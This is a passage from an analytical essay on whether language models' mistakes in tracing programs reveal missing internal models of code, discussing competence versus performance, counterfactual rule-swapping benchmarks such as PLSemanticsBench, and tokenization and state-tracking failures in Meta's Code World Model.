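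A signature could include more than the wrong answer. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) measured how well signs of uncertainty in a model's written reasoning predict a wrong answer. In 14 of 23 combinations of model and benchmark, these signs were most informative before the end of the reasoning, which the researchers interpret as early commitment to a wrong path. In the other nine, they became more informative until the end. For most of the 14, however, the early peak was within the range of statistical error. The pattern also varied within a single model: Qwen3.5-122B-A10B showed early commitment on mathematics problems and persistent uncertainty on science and programming. Early commitment would also do little to distinguish a faulty rule from recall, since either could lead a model to settle on a wrong answer at once.

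A faulty rule that a model applies consistently is evidence that it has an internal model of the task, although a wrong one. To answer 14 for one loop and 27 for another, the model has to use the numbers in the program and combine them in a regular way. Yetman makes the same point with his map of Toronto. Someone who lines up the map's compass rose the wrong way round will reliably get lost, in a way that depends on what the map shows, but it would be odd to say that they had no map.

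Some programs give stronger evidence than others. A model could get 14 from a formula, the sum of the numbers from 1 to 5 minus 1, without tracking the running total. If the loop instead doubles the total before adding each number, that formula no longer works. For `range(2, 5)`, the total goes from 2 to 7 to 18, and a model that wrongly includes 5 gets 41. That answer would be hard to reach by recall or an ordinary slip, so the most natural explanation is that the model carried the total through the loop with one wrong rule about where to stop.

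### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky (1965) distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in actual situations. People who know a language perfectly well still misspeak. To study what they know, a linguist has to set aside the effects of limited memory, distraction, and errors that Chomsky calls "random or characteristic".

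An error can be characteristic of a system without coming from faulty knowledge. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a sentence in which Sherry yelps when "the dog who bit the cat that Jay's son Ross fed barked". Most English speakers stumble over it, and would stumble over others built the same way, because they run out of working memory. So consistent errors aren't enough to show that a model has learned a faulty rule. A memory limit should cause more errors as a task gets longer, whereas a faulty rule should cause them even in the shortest cases. For example, a model that takes a range to include its end will give 3 as the sum of `range(1, 2)`, where the right answer is 1 and there is almost nothing to remember.

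The psychologist Firestone thinks researchers should make the same distinction when they compare people with machines, and he uses two cases from psychology to show that it can lead to either conclusion. Infants drop their toys, which could mean that they don't know objects fall or only that they can't control their hands well. To test this without relying on hand control, psychologists showed infants objects that seemed to float without support. The infants stared at these longer than at supported objects, which suggests they expected the unsupported ones to fall.

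The other case is a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Chimpanzees raised around people don't learn to speak, but this might be because their vocal tracts are unsuited to English. Researchers therefore had Nim raised among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases, but never the rules for building sentences. Since signing didn't depend on his vocal tract, it became more reasonable to conclude that he lacked the capacity to learn those rules.

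Firestone finds a similar result for machines in a study of nine image-recognition networks, which are of an older kind than today's language models. The networks could learn to judge whether two shapes touched, but were at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. The pictures were simple, and people and networks chose between the same two answers. Firestone can't find a superficial obstacle that would explain the failure, so he concludes that the difference between people and these networks is probably deep.

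### Three ways to fail despite competence

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) adapt the distinction between performance and competence to language models. To avoid assuming that a model "knows" anything, they define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They then describe three things that can make a competent model fail.

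A wrong answer can come from an auxiliary task demand, which is something the test requires in addition to the ability it is supposed to measure. Suppose a researcher asks a model which is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The model needs grammar, but it also has to follow the question and report a judgement. The researcher could instead compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences, which doesn't require the model to report anything. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared these methods on three Flan-T5 models and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, and the direct comparison nearly always gave better results. Hu and Levy conclude that failing the question doesn't show that a model lacks the grammar.

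A wrong answer can also result from a computational limit. A student may fail to solve a problem mentally but solve it at once with pen and paper, and written reasoning can help a language model in the same way. Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experimental model, Huginn-0125, that can repeat an internal calculation many times before it produces a word. It had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

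The last is interference, where a network has a mechanism that would give the right answer but another mechanism disrupts it. The evidence comes from small networks trained on modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. These networks first memorise their training examples and later form a general method. For a while they contain both, and the memorised answers still cause errors on new problems.

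Interference complicates the `range` example. An answer of 15 to `range(2, 5)` is good evidence that the answer came from recall, but much weaker evidence that the model has no rule for `range`, because recall may have overridden the rule this time. To find out, a researcher would have to test the model on loops that look less like a familiar sum. If the model gets those right, it probably has the rule but doesn't always use it.

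### Is there a double standard?

Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence unevenly. Psychologists accept that a person can succeed without competence, for example by cheating on a test, or fail despite having it, for example because of nerves. Researchers who study language models readily acknowledge the first possibility but seldom the second. Millière and Rathkopf suspect that this comes from a reasonable wish to avoid treating models as human, but they think it has produced its own bias.

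A related problem is that researchers may expect a network to be almost perfect before they credit it with human-like grammar, while ignoring the grammatical mistakes people make, as Millière (2024) points out in *Language Models as Models of Language*. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this habit "anthropofabulation", and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes it as scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence. The same problem applies to program tracing, since failing to reproduce a 300-line trace from memory without an error wouldn't show that a programmer doesn't understand loops.

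The charge of bias seems less true of researchers in general now than it was in 2024. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the distinction as applying in both directions, and warns that failing a test doesn't prove the absence of a capacity. But this principle is easier to accept than to apply, because researchers still have to decide whether a particular failed trace counts as evidence about what is inside the model.

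### The sceptic's reply

Some sceptics deny that language models have a competence separate from their performance. According to the abstract of a talk published by the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM, 2024), the architectures behind current models lack this distinction. As Hu and Levy reconstruct the argument, a model's weights and the preceding text completely determine the probabilities of the next word, and the model computes these every time. Tiredness and distraction cannot interfere with its performance, so on this view any failure must be a failure of competence, and extra time would not help.

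This argument is weaker now that models can write out their reasoning, because extra time does help them. A deterministic process can also produce an answer without every part contributing to it, as the networks with two ways of adding show. Millière does accept part of the argument, conceding that badly designed test conditions aren't quite what Chomsky had in mind. He thinks closer parallels are competing mechanisms and cases where a network misrepresents a feature of one sentence that it can represent in others.

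A better objection is that nobody can test a claim of competence if its defender can excuse every failure. Whenever a model traces a program incorrectly, the defender can blame the program's length, an awkward format, misleading variable names, too little room to reason, or interference from some other mechanism. Interference is an especially convenient excuse because nobody can see it from outside the model. If "ideal conditions" just means whatever conditions the model succeeds in, any model that ever succeeds is competent by definition.

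The law of likelihood shows how much damage this does. Suppose a failure has a probability of 0.9 if the model has no internal model of the task, and 0.1 if it has one. Each failure then counts nine to one against an internal model. Now suppose a defender allows for so many possible obstacles that a model with an internal model would fail 60% of the time. A failure now counts only 1.5 to 1 against. A success, which has a probability of 0.4 with an internal model and 0.1 without, still counts four to one in favour. The defender gets a lot of credit for successes and pays very little for failures, and nothing in the original claim required the figure of 60%. (These probabilities are invented too.)

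Linguists have the same problem, so the sceptic isn't holding language models to an unusual standard. Ramchand (2025), who defends Chomsky's approach, urges her colleagues to support their explanatory claims by developing a theory of how competence relates to performance. Without such a theory, a linguist can use performance to explain any sentence that doesn't fit the grammar.

### What an excuse must predict

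The sceptic is right about excuses that come after the failure and lead to no further test. But a good excuse predicts which change to the task will restore success, and preferably also which changes won't. The psychologists who blamed infants' hands had to expect a better result from a test without hands. Those who blamed Nim's throat also had to expect a better result from a test that didn't depend on it, but the result contradicted their prediction.

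Models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses an excuse for this error that could be tested. A model receives the word as a few tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters, so the failure may have more to do with how the model receives the word than with how it counts. If so, the model should do much better when the letters are separated by spaces. Writing the word in capitals without spaces might change the tokens, but wouldn't generally fix the problem.

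A defender might make the same excuse when a model tracing a loop through a string of 50 characters stops too early. Suppose that, with commas separating the characters, a model with the right rules would succeed 90% of the time and a model without them 20% of the time. A success would then be 4.5 to 1 evidence that the model has the rules, and a failure would be 8 to 1 evidence that it doesn't.

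The change also has to remove an obstacle without doing the task for the model. Giving a student pen and paper does this, but giving them a worked solution to copy does not. Many changes fall in between. A few solved examples in the prompt may clarify the question, but they may also teach the model the rule. Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether the cause of the failure lies in the parts of the system that explain its successes. That is a sensible question but hard to answer without looking inside the network. From outside, researchers can at best choose changes that would be of little use to a system that lacked the competence. For instance, when researchers gave models the correct result of a calculation the models had got wrong, the models still had to apply the rest of the program's rules themselves, and many did.

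Sceptics have to make predictions too. Grzankowski and colleagues complain that people often explain a model's behaviour by saying that it is only predicting the next token or multiplying matrices. Both descriptions fit anything a model could do, so we can't use them to predict what it will do. The claim that a model is only recalling the answer is more useful, provided that the sceptic specifies which answer the model has stored and which new program will reveal the recall.

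### From uneven performance to shallow processing

Many critics rely on a pattern of results rather than a single error. A model does well on a task but fails when someone changes the wording or a detail, so they conclude that it succeeded without really understanding the task. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the robustness strategy and compare it to a tutor's reasoning about a student who does well on the tutor's arithmetic tests but scores only at chance on tests set by other teachers. The tutor might suspect that the student cheated, or that the tests reused old questions and the student memorised the answers.

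They set out the argument in three steps:

1. If a model has a capability, it should perform robustly on every type of task for which that capability is enough.
2. The model fails at some task of that type.
3. We should therefore be less confident that it has the capability, because the capability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

The conclusion is only that we should lower our confidence. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the argument can be informative, but they raise four difficulties. The most basic is that a failure counts against the capability only if we can't explain it equally well while assuming the model has the capability, which leads back to the dispute over excuses. The student is an easy case because scoring at chance on every other test is very hard to reconcile with knowing arithmetic, whereas one failure among many successes is much easier to explain.

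They also point to errors that people regularly make. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Language models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle, in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon then refuses to operate on his son. The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother died. Critics took this as proof that models only repeat their training data.

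The wrong answer to the riddle is a clear error signature of recall, since it would be hard to reach by reasoning about the changed story. But the critics' conclusion is too broad, just as it would be too broad to conclude that people who fall for the question about Moses can't reason about the Bible. The answer is strong evidence about how the model handled that riddle, but much weaker evidence about how it handles problems that don't resemble famous ones.

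The third difficulty is deciding how new a test needs to be. Changing the names in a familiar puzzle may not prevent a model from recalling the answer, so success proves little. But if the test is too unlike anything in training, a failure may reflect only that unfamiliarity. Nobody has a principled way to choose the right degree of novelty. People also do better on problems in a familiar form.

Finally, the capability has to be defined exactly, because the definition determines which errors count against it. If "understanding Python" includes tracing an 800-line program without a mistake, a single error would refute it, but no programmer meets that standard either. If it means only getting simple loops right most of the time, almost no failure would count. The three requirements for an internal model help because each leads to a narrower claim. One such claim is that the model knows where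 `range` stops. A mistake in adding large numbers doesn't refute this, but consistently answering 14 for the sum of `range(2, 5)` does, because that total includes 5. Another claim is that the model can carry a total through a loop. The 14 doesn't refute that one. It would be in doubt if the model gave the right value for each pass when asked about it separately, but kept losing the total when it had to run the whole loop.

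## Do models follow the rules they are given or the rules they are used to?

A wrong answer is easier to interpret when the usual rules and the correct rules predict different results. Researchers can arrange this by changing what a program's symbols mean and giving the model the new meanings. Take this loop, with `i` starting at 0:

```
while (i < 3) { i = i + 1; }
```

A loop that counts `i` up from 0 while `i < 3` normally ends with `i` at 3. If `<` means "greater than", the loop never runs, because 0 is not greater than 3, so `i` stays at 0. A model that answers 3 has very probably used the ordinary meaning of `<`.

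A different starting value separates more possibilities. Suppose that `i` starts at 5, `<` means "greater than" and `+` means "minus". The loop now counts down and stops at 3. Under the ordinary rules it would never run, and `i` would stay at 5. If a model applies the new `<` but not the new `+`, its loop will count upwards forever.

Tests like this, which researchers call counterfactual tasks, keep the form of a familiar task but change an assumption behind it, such as addition in base nine, where 7 + 5 is 13. Older tests of shortcuts mostly changed the input and kept the rules the same. Thimmaiah and colleagues cite a 2019 test showing that language models used superficial cues to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and a study from the same year showing that image networks relied more on texture than shape. For code, Marinov and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which nonsensical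 or misleading names for variables and functions made an older model, CodeBERT, much worse at analysing programs.

Redefined symbols also occur in ordinary programming. A Python programmer can define a type of object for which `+` subtracts, so that "adding" 10 and 3 gives 7.

### Swapped symbols and unfamiliar symbols

PLSemanticsBench, which Thimmaiah and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is a large test of this kind. With each program, written in a small C-like language, the model receives the language's rules and instructions to use only those rules and assume they are correct.

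The benchmark has two altered versions of the language. One swaps the meanings of twelve familiar operators in pairs, such as `+` with `-`, `<` with `>`, and `==` with `!=`. The other replaces all the operators and control words such as `while` with symbols from Caucasian Albanian, a rarely seen script. Each symbol means the same as the operator or word it replaces, but the model can learn these meanings only from the rules.

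The researchers also wrote the rules in two notations. The small-step notation has 78 rules, each covering one tiny step. Addition takes three: one to work out the left side, one to work out the right side and one to add the results. The other notation, K, is coarser, with 36 rules and only one for addition.

To check that the models could read these notations, the researchers asked them to match rules with plain-language descriptions, choosing from five options. Most models scored close to 100%, even with the altered rules, but Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o-mini scored about 80% to 90% when picking the small-step rule that fitted a description.

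In the main task, a model has to give the final value of every variable in a program, and one wrong value makes the whole answer wrong. Eleven models attempted 162 programs adapted by hand from public collections. Half of the programs are 19 lines or shorter, and random strings replace any variable names that might reveal a program's purpose. The table shows the percentage of programs that each of six models got right. Llama 3.3 is an ordinary model prompted to write out its reasoning, and the other five are reasoning models.

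| Model | Small-step, usual | Small-step, swapped | Small-step, unfamiliar | K, usual | K, swapped | K, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 | 98 | 71 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 95 | 3 | 77 | 93 | 21 | 72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77 | 2 | 48 | 75 | 3 | 56 |

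The scores for the usual rules don't show whether the models read them. With no rules in the prompt, GPT-5-mini scored 100% and QwQ 93%, so they could do nearly all of the task from what they already knew about C. The altered rules do test whether a model uses what it is given. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, made almost no errors on short programs with altered rules.

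### Why the gap points to interference

With small-step rules, QwQ fell from 98% to 7% when familiar symbols swapped meanings, but only to 86% when unfamiliar symbols replaced them. The most natural explanation for the gap is that a familiar symbol's old meaning interferes with its new one. If the difficulty were in following new rules generally, the unfamiliar symbols should have caused at least as much trouble, because they replace more of the language and a model that forgets what one of them means can't fall back on memory.

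Unfamiliar symbols still lower most models' accuracy. Each rare character takes up several tokens, which makes the prompt longer, but this didn't explain GPT-4o-mini's low accuracy. When it was given symbols that take one token each, its accuracy with small-step rules fell from 8.4% to 7.0%.

Some models may have noticed the new meaning of `+`, taken it for a typing mistake and ignored it. That would weaken the test as evidence, because those models could have followed the rules but made a bad decision about the instructions. The statement in the prompt that the rules are correct makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The models' written reasoning might show how often this happened, but Thimmaiah and colleagues don't report an analysis of it.

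When the symbols were swapped, QwQ got 71% of the programs right with the K rules but only 7% with the small-step rules. This difference is hard to explain, because both notations make the same swaps. Chance can't account for it, since the scores varied little over three runs. QwQ can evidently override the old meanings, so its 7% looks more like the interference that Millière and Rathkopf describe than a fixed inability.

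The notation may be part of the cause. A K rule for addition has the program's symbol on one side and a separately labelled operation, `+Int`, on the other. A small-step rule uses ordinary signs for both, so the swapped rule for `+` presumably has a `+` with a changed meaning next to a `-` with its usual one. But notation can't be the only cause, because o3-mini did better with the small-step rules (63%) than with K (41%), and GPT-5-mini scored 79% with both.

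*Code over Words* (2026), which also studies how models override what they have learned, found that how a problem is represented determines whether larger models do better or worse. A single score for "following new rules" can therefore be misleading if it is reported without the notation used in the test.

### What written reasoning adds

Four of the eleven models don't reason at length by default, so the researchers tested them both with and without a request to explain their steps. Writing out the steps raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 25% to 77% with the usual small-step rules and from 12% to 48% with unfamiliar symbols, but with swapped symbols its score went from 5% to 2%. The other three models followed the same pattern, and none of the four scored above 4% on swapped small-step programs when writing out the steps.

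This makes sense if written reasoning mainly helps a model keep track of the state. A model that writes "`i` is 0" can read the value back later, but it still has to evaluate `0 < 3`. If it then uses the ordinary meaning of `<`, the mistake will carry into later steps even if its notes are careful. Written steps may help with unfamiliar symbols because the model has no ready answer for them and has to look up the rule, which the steps give it room to do.

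Training a model to reason at length doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Three Llama and Qwen reasoning models, which DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 model, scored only 2% or 3% on swapped small-step programs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98%. Something other than the length of the reasoning must explain the gap, but the results don't show what.

### Longer programs, single statements and full traces

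The researchers gave the three best models two harder collections of programs. A language model had translated one collection from solutions to programming contests, and a fuzzer had generated the other at random. The translated programs have a median length of 106 lines, and the random ones 794. These are the results with small-step rules:

| Model | Translated, usual | Translated, swapped | Translated, unfamiliar | Random, usual | Random, swapped | Random, unfamiliar |
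|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 87 | 93 | 69 | 39 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 95 | 65 | 90 | 55 | 17 | 23 |
| QwQ 32B | 82 | 4 | 63 | 15 | 0 | 1 |

Swapped symbols did hurt Gemini on the random programs, where it fell from 69% to 39%. But it also fell to 47% with unfamiliar symbols, which have no old meaning to interfere. So perhaps 8 of the 30 points it lost came from the conflict with old meanings, and the rest from the general difficulty of applying new rules throughout a long program. The conflict seems to have had a larger effect with K rules, where Gemini got 26% with swapped symbols and 49% with unfamiliar ones. On the translated programs, nearly all of GPT-5-mini's loss came from the swap.

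In another task, the model doesn't have to track changing values. It receives one statement and the current state, and has to list the rules that apply to the statement in the right order. The small-step results hardly support Thimmaiah and colleagues' conclusion that old meanings dominate here too. Swapping symbols lowered no model's score by more than 9 points, and QwQ fell only from 49% to 44%. Some scores fell further with K rules, such as o3-mini's, which dropped from 93% to 65%.

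QwQ's much smaller drop in this task has at least two possible explanations. One is that some statements, such as declarations, contain no swapped symbol, whereas a whole program nearly always contains several. Another is that a model may name the right rule when asked but still calculate by the old one when it runs the program. Testing this would require asking for both the rule and the result on the same statements.

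In the last task, a model must give every rule and every intermediate state for a whole program. Seven of the eleven models got nothing right. The highest score was 35%, which Gemini got with altered small-step rules, both swapped and unfamiliar. With the usual rules, it got 32%. The paper's summary cites the 35% as a sign of how far models are from following supplied rules over many steps. Since Gemini did no better with the usual rules, the top score must be low mainly because the task is long and strict, not because models fall back on the usual rules.

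### Do the wrong answers match the usual rules?

If a model follows the usual rules instead of the ones it is given, its wrong answers should match the answers the usual rules give. Finding that match would be decisive, and checking for it would be easy because a computer can run every program under both sets of rules. Thimmaiah and colleagues don't report this comparison. Their appendices show which kinds of program the models failed on and how many variables they got right, but not whether the wrong values were the ones ordinary C would give.

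The counts of correct variables are compatible with QwQ applying the usual rules instead of the swapped ones. With swapped small-step rules, it got 38% of variables right on average but only 7% of whole programs. One program in the benchmark adds up the even numbers from 3 to 8. It has four variables: the two limits, a counter and the sum. The limits never change, so a model that applied the usual rules would get those two right and the counter and sum wrong, scoring 50% on variables but failing the program.

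With the usual small-step rules, the three DeepSeek-trained models and the four ordinary models that wrote out their steps scored between 58% and 95%. With swapped symbols, all seven scored between 2% and 4%. If they had been trying to apply the new rules and slipping occasionally, the models that did better with the usual rules should have kept some of their advantage. Uniformly low scores would be expected if all seven ran the usual rules and succeeded only on the few programs for which both sets of rules give the same result.

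Even a perfect match might not distinguish running the usual rules from recalling an answer. It depends on how the researchers prepared the programs, and their paper describes this in two ways. In one place, the programs stay identical while the rules change. Elsewhere, the researchers transform the programs to go with each set of rules. The program that adds even numbers shows why this matters, since its normal result is 18:

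- If the text stays the same, the new rules give a sum of 0, because the loop's condition is false from the start. A model that runs the usual rules will answer 18, but so will one that recalls the familiar program.
- If the researchers exchange the symbols so that the program still gives 18 under the new rules, a model that recalls the familiar program will answer 18 and be right. One that runs the usual rules on the new text will answer 0.

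Marinov and colleagues use the same swaps in their follow-up study, but with a different set of unfamiliar symbols, and they say the programs were modified to contain the swapped symbols. If the programs in the original benchmark were also modified this way, its very low scores are evidence against simple recall. A model would have had to read the altered text and apply the ordinary rules to it, which is a step towards having an internal model of ordinary C. The comparison between swapped and unfamiliar symbols would also be cleaner, because every version of a program would require the same calculations.

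### Judging whether a program is valid

Working out final values takes many steps, so models might fail for reasons unrelated to the new rules. Marinov and colleagues (October 2026) therefore set a simpler task, in which a model only has to decide whether a program runs without an error and, if it doesn't, which rule describes the error. They took 491 valid programs from the benchmark and made five faulty copies of each, with a different kind of error in each copy. They tested models from the Qwen2.5-Coder, Ministral 3 and DeepSeek families. Random guessing would score about 17%.

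This table shows the three best models with small-step rules. The Ministral and Qwen models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked for it, and the DeepSeek model does so by default.

| Model | Human-written, usual | Human-written, swapped | Human-written, unfamiliar | Random, usual | Random, swapped | Random, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 98 | 71 | 88 | 90 | 57 | 57 |
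| Ministral 3 14B | 99 | 78 | 89 | 76 | 51 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 97 | 78 | 68 | 77 | 44 | 29 |

The overall result at first seems to contradict the argument for interference. Across all the models, the median fall on human-written programs was 19 points for swapped symbols and 32 for unfamiliar ones. Most models had more trouble with unfamiliar symbols, but DeepSeek-Qwen 32B had a larger fall for swapped ones.

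The kinds of error in the test probably explain much of this. They are a `break` or `continue` outside any loop, a division or remainder by zero, and the use of an undeclared variable. Swapping symbols leaves `break`, `continue` and the remainder sign `%` alone, so it directly changes only the division. The unfamiliar version replaces all of these symbols, so it gives a model more to look up in this task, while the swap rarely conflicts with what the model is used to.

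Where the swap applies, it seems to lower accuracy a lot. In the modified programs, a division such as `3045 / 0` would presumably become `3045 * 0`, which looks harmless to anyone who reads `*` as multiplication. One program in six contains a division by zero, so a model that missed all of these and got everything else right would score 83%. With swapped symbols, the three best models scored 71% to 81% on human-written programs across the two notations, and Marinov and colleagues confirm that accuracy on division by zero fell. On the random programs, scores dropped far below 83%, so the models must have been making other mistakes there.

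The most common mistake was to judge a faulty program valid. On human-written programs, the three best models each made 661 to 1,028 wrong predictions across all versions of the rules, and 509 to 779 of these were this mistake. Misreading divisions would cause it, but so would a general expectation that code works, which may also have led other models to predict too many passing tests. Breaking down the errors by both type and set of rules would help to separate these two explanations.

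Some of the other mistakes have little to do with understanding the rules. In one five-line program, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly recognised the error of taking a remainder after division by zero but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23. The test counts this as wrong, just as if the model had missed the error.

### Can a model know C well and still fail?

Marinov and colleagues conclude that models still rely heavily on patterns from training and don't yet reason reliably from supplied rules. That is a fair description of most of the models they tested. But it doesn't rule out an internal model of how programs run, because a network could represent the rules of ordinary C perfectly, use them to update the state at every step, and still be unable to follow different rules when given them.

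People also find it hard to override a practised meaning. In the Stroop test, they name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed, and they are slower when the word "red" is in blue ink. Nobody concludes from this that they don't know what "red" means. But the comparison with models is limited, because people in this test mostly give the right answer. QwQ got 93% of short programs wrong in the small-step notation when `+` and `-` had changed places, even though it could write out as many steps as it liked. A programmer with a pencil and plenty of time would probably not get that many wrong.

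There is some independent evidence that models represent ordinary code in a general way. *Beyond Syntax How Do LLMs Understand Code* used probes to study how networks represent variable declarations and where in a program a name is valid, and found representations that don't depend on any one programming language. A network could have these representations and still follow the wrong rule for `+`, since that rule concerns a different part of what a program means.

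Whether a failure is evidence against an internal model also depends on the task. A language model that answers 3 for the loop at the start of this section is correct if the task is to run ordinary C, but has a faulty rule if the task is to run the language the prompt describes. In Jacob Andreas's terms, a network that can trace C but can't change the meaning of `<` is like an orrery rather than a simulator.

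Gemini 2.5 Pro did follow the changed rules on short programs, and recall is unlikely to explain its 98% score. The answer has to include every variable, even counters that nobody had a reason to publish with the solution. So at least one model from 2025 could apply rules that conflicted with the usual ones, and the other models' failures can't reflect a limit of language models in general.

Success of this kind is still weaker evidence of an internal model than it may seem, because the prompt supplies the rules and written reasoning can hold the state. A wrong answer that exactly matched ordinary C would in one respect be stronger evidence, because the rules of ordinary C weren't in the prompt, so the network must have supplied them.

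It isn't clear how easily training could make models more flexible. *Code over Words* trained models on pairs of cases with contradictory rules, which worked better than methods that use more computation to search for an answer when the question is asked. Learning a new language may be harder. For *Syntax Without Semantics*, Bannihatti Kumar, Makhija and colleagues (2026) invented a small language, PyLang, that no model could have seen in training, and trained three Qwen3 models to write programs in it. The models quickly learned to write valid PyLang, but their ability to solve problems in Python didn't carry over. Because they had to write programs rather than trace them, the models may have understood each PyLang command but had trouble combining them.

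## Which failures come from something other than a missing model?

A language model that has learned every rule of Python can still make mistakes when tracing a program. It may misidentify the characters in a string, run out of tokens before it reaches the answer, lose track of its position in the code, or make one small error that makes every later step wrong. Researchers have tried to isolate these causes, mostly by changing one part of the task and checking whether the failures disappear. Nearly all the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier.

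Meta's Code World Model is a good subject because it was trained extensively on tracing programs. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes how the 32-billion-parameter model was trained first on ordinary text and code, then on records of real Python runs. The records alternate between variable values and lines of code, with dots in place of any value that hasn't changed. If `x` is 3 and the line is `y = x + 1`, the next entry gives `y` as 4 and dots for `x`. The model learns to write such a record from the program's text, so when it traces a program, every value it needs is somewhere in what it has already written.

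In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) had the model trace programs in this format. The model correctly answered 85.0% of 800 questions from CRUXEval and 91.4% of 723 from HumanEval. Meta's team reports 94.3% on CRUXEval, so some of the failures may come from the format or the prompt.

### Strings and tokens

On CRUXEval, strings made up 46% of the correct outputs but 73% of the wrong answers. That is about 83 errors in 371 string questions (22%), compared with 31 in the 429 others (7%). On HumanEval, strings made up 17% of the outputs but 44% of the wrong answers.

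To check whether programs that produce strings are simply harder, Rahmani built programs with a fixed structure, in which one function's result goes straight into the next. With five nested functions, the model got all 70 tests right for seven other kinds of data, including numbers, lists and single characters. For strings, it got 75% right with two nested functions, 58% with three, 39% with four and 25% with five. Rahmani had kept only functions that the model individually got right at least 90% of the time, with an average of 95.3%. If the errors were independent, five functions in a row should succeed about 79% of the time.

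Rahmani concludes that the problem is how the model represents strings. But the string functions also require much more work than the others, which do things like double a number or add a 0 to a list, and this could also explain the failures. In one string test, the model had to put hyphens between the letters of "qgjucy" and then twice apply a function that alternates lower and upper case. The answer is "q-g-j-u-c-y", because the hyphens move every letter to a lower-case position, but working it out means checking eleven characters twice. A fairer test would apply the same operations to a list of single characters, which would keep the amount of work the same and make the boundaries between characters visible.

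One error shows how tokenization could cause these failures. The program splits "a-.-.b" wherever "-." occurs, which should give "a", an empty string and "b". The model output "a", "-" and "b". The separator "-." is a single token on its own, but the longer string seems to be tokenized as "a", "-", ".-", "." and "b". The token ".-" joins the end of one separator to the start of the next, so finding the separators requires information about how the tokens are spelled.

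This explanation is plausible, but the error doesn't prove it. Rahmani's appendix lists the same answer among errors in which the model misunderstands Python's built-in methods, and a faulty rule for the `rsplit` method could also have produced it. Testing with a separator that always keeps its own token would help tell these explanations apart, because a model with a token problem should then succeed, while one with a faulty rule should still fail.

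Rahmani also rewrote the failed programs so that hidden intermediate values had their own variables and some string operations became loops over single characters. This fixed more than a third of the failures and raised the CRUXEval score from 85.0% to 90.4%. On programs with five nested string functions, the score rose only from 25% to 28%. This small gain isn't strong evidence against the token explanation, because the rewriting covered only a few operations and didn't change `rsplit` or any search for more than one character.

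Whether a failure caused by tokenization shows that an internal model is missing depends on the claim being tested. Such a failure doesn't refute the claim that a language model has learned Python's rules, just as miscounting the letters in "strawberry" doesn't show that it can't count. But a program's state includes the contents of its strings, so a network that can't work out which characters a string contains is missing part of the state, even if it tracks numbers and lists perfectly.

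### Traces that run out of room

Writing out the state after every line takes a lot of tokens, and a trace that reaches the limit ends without an answer. Rahmani's paper gives the limit as 8,000 tokens, while a blog post with the same title gives 32,000. Traces reached the limit in 0.8% of the CRUXEval tests and 4.1% of the HumanEval tests, which was nearly half of the HumanEval failures.

A cut-off trace is very weak evidence about the model's rules if the correct trace wouldn't have fitted either. That isn't always the case. One of Rahmani's examples contains this loop:

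```
for n in numbers[index:]:
    numbers.insert(index, n)
```

Rahmani attributes the cut-off to an infinite loop over a growing list, but in Python `numbers[index:]` makes a copy, so adding to `numbers` can't lengthen the loop. The correct answer is the short list [-2, 4, -4]. A model that keeps going has probably applied a faulty rule, treating the copy as the original. Researchers could find similar cases by running each program and checking whether its correct trace fits within the limit.

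### Losing the place in a long program

To test state tracking with as little else as possible, Rahmani used a task called permutation tracking. A program gives five variables their starting values and then shuffles them again and again:

```
a, b, c, d, e = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
a, b, c, d, e = b, a, e, c, d
a, b, c, d, e = d, b, a, e, c
```

Python reads all the old values before it assigns any new ones. After the second line, the values are 2, 1, 5, 3 and 4, and after the third they are 3, 1, 2, 4 and 5. The model has to give the final values after 8 to 128 shuffles. The task involves no strings, branches or sums, so it resembles the game in which a player follows what is under each cup as a dealer moves the cups around.

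The Code World Model's accuracy collapsed at around 64 shuffles. The errors mostly began when the model wrote down the wrong next command. In a smaller example with three variables, `a`, `b` and `c` were 6, 8 and 6, and the next command was `a, b, c = b, a, c`. The model instead wrote `a, b, c = c, a, b` and gave the new values as 6, 6 and 8. Those values are correct for the command it wrote, so it applied the assignment rule correctly but to the wrong command.

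Rahmani then supplied the correct command at each step and asked only for the resulting values. Accuracy at 128 steps was about 90%. Rahmani concludes that the model can carry state accurately over long sequences and that its failures come mainly from inventing commands.

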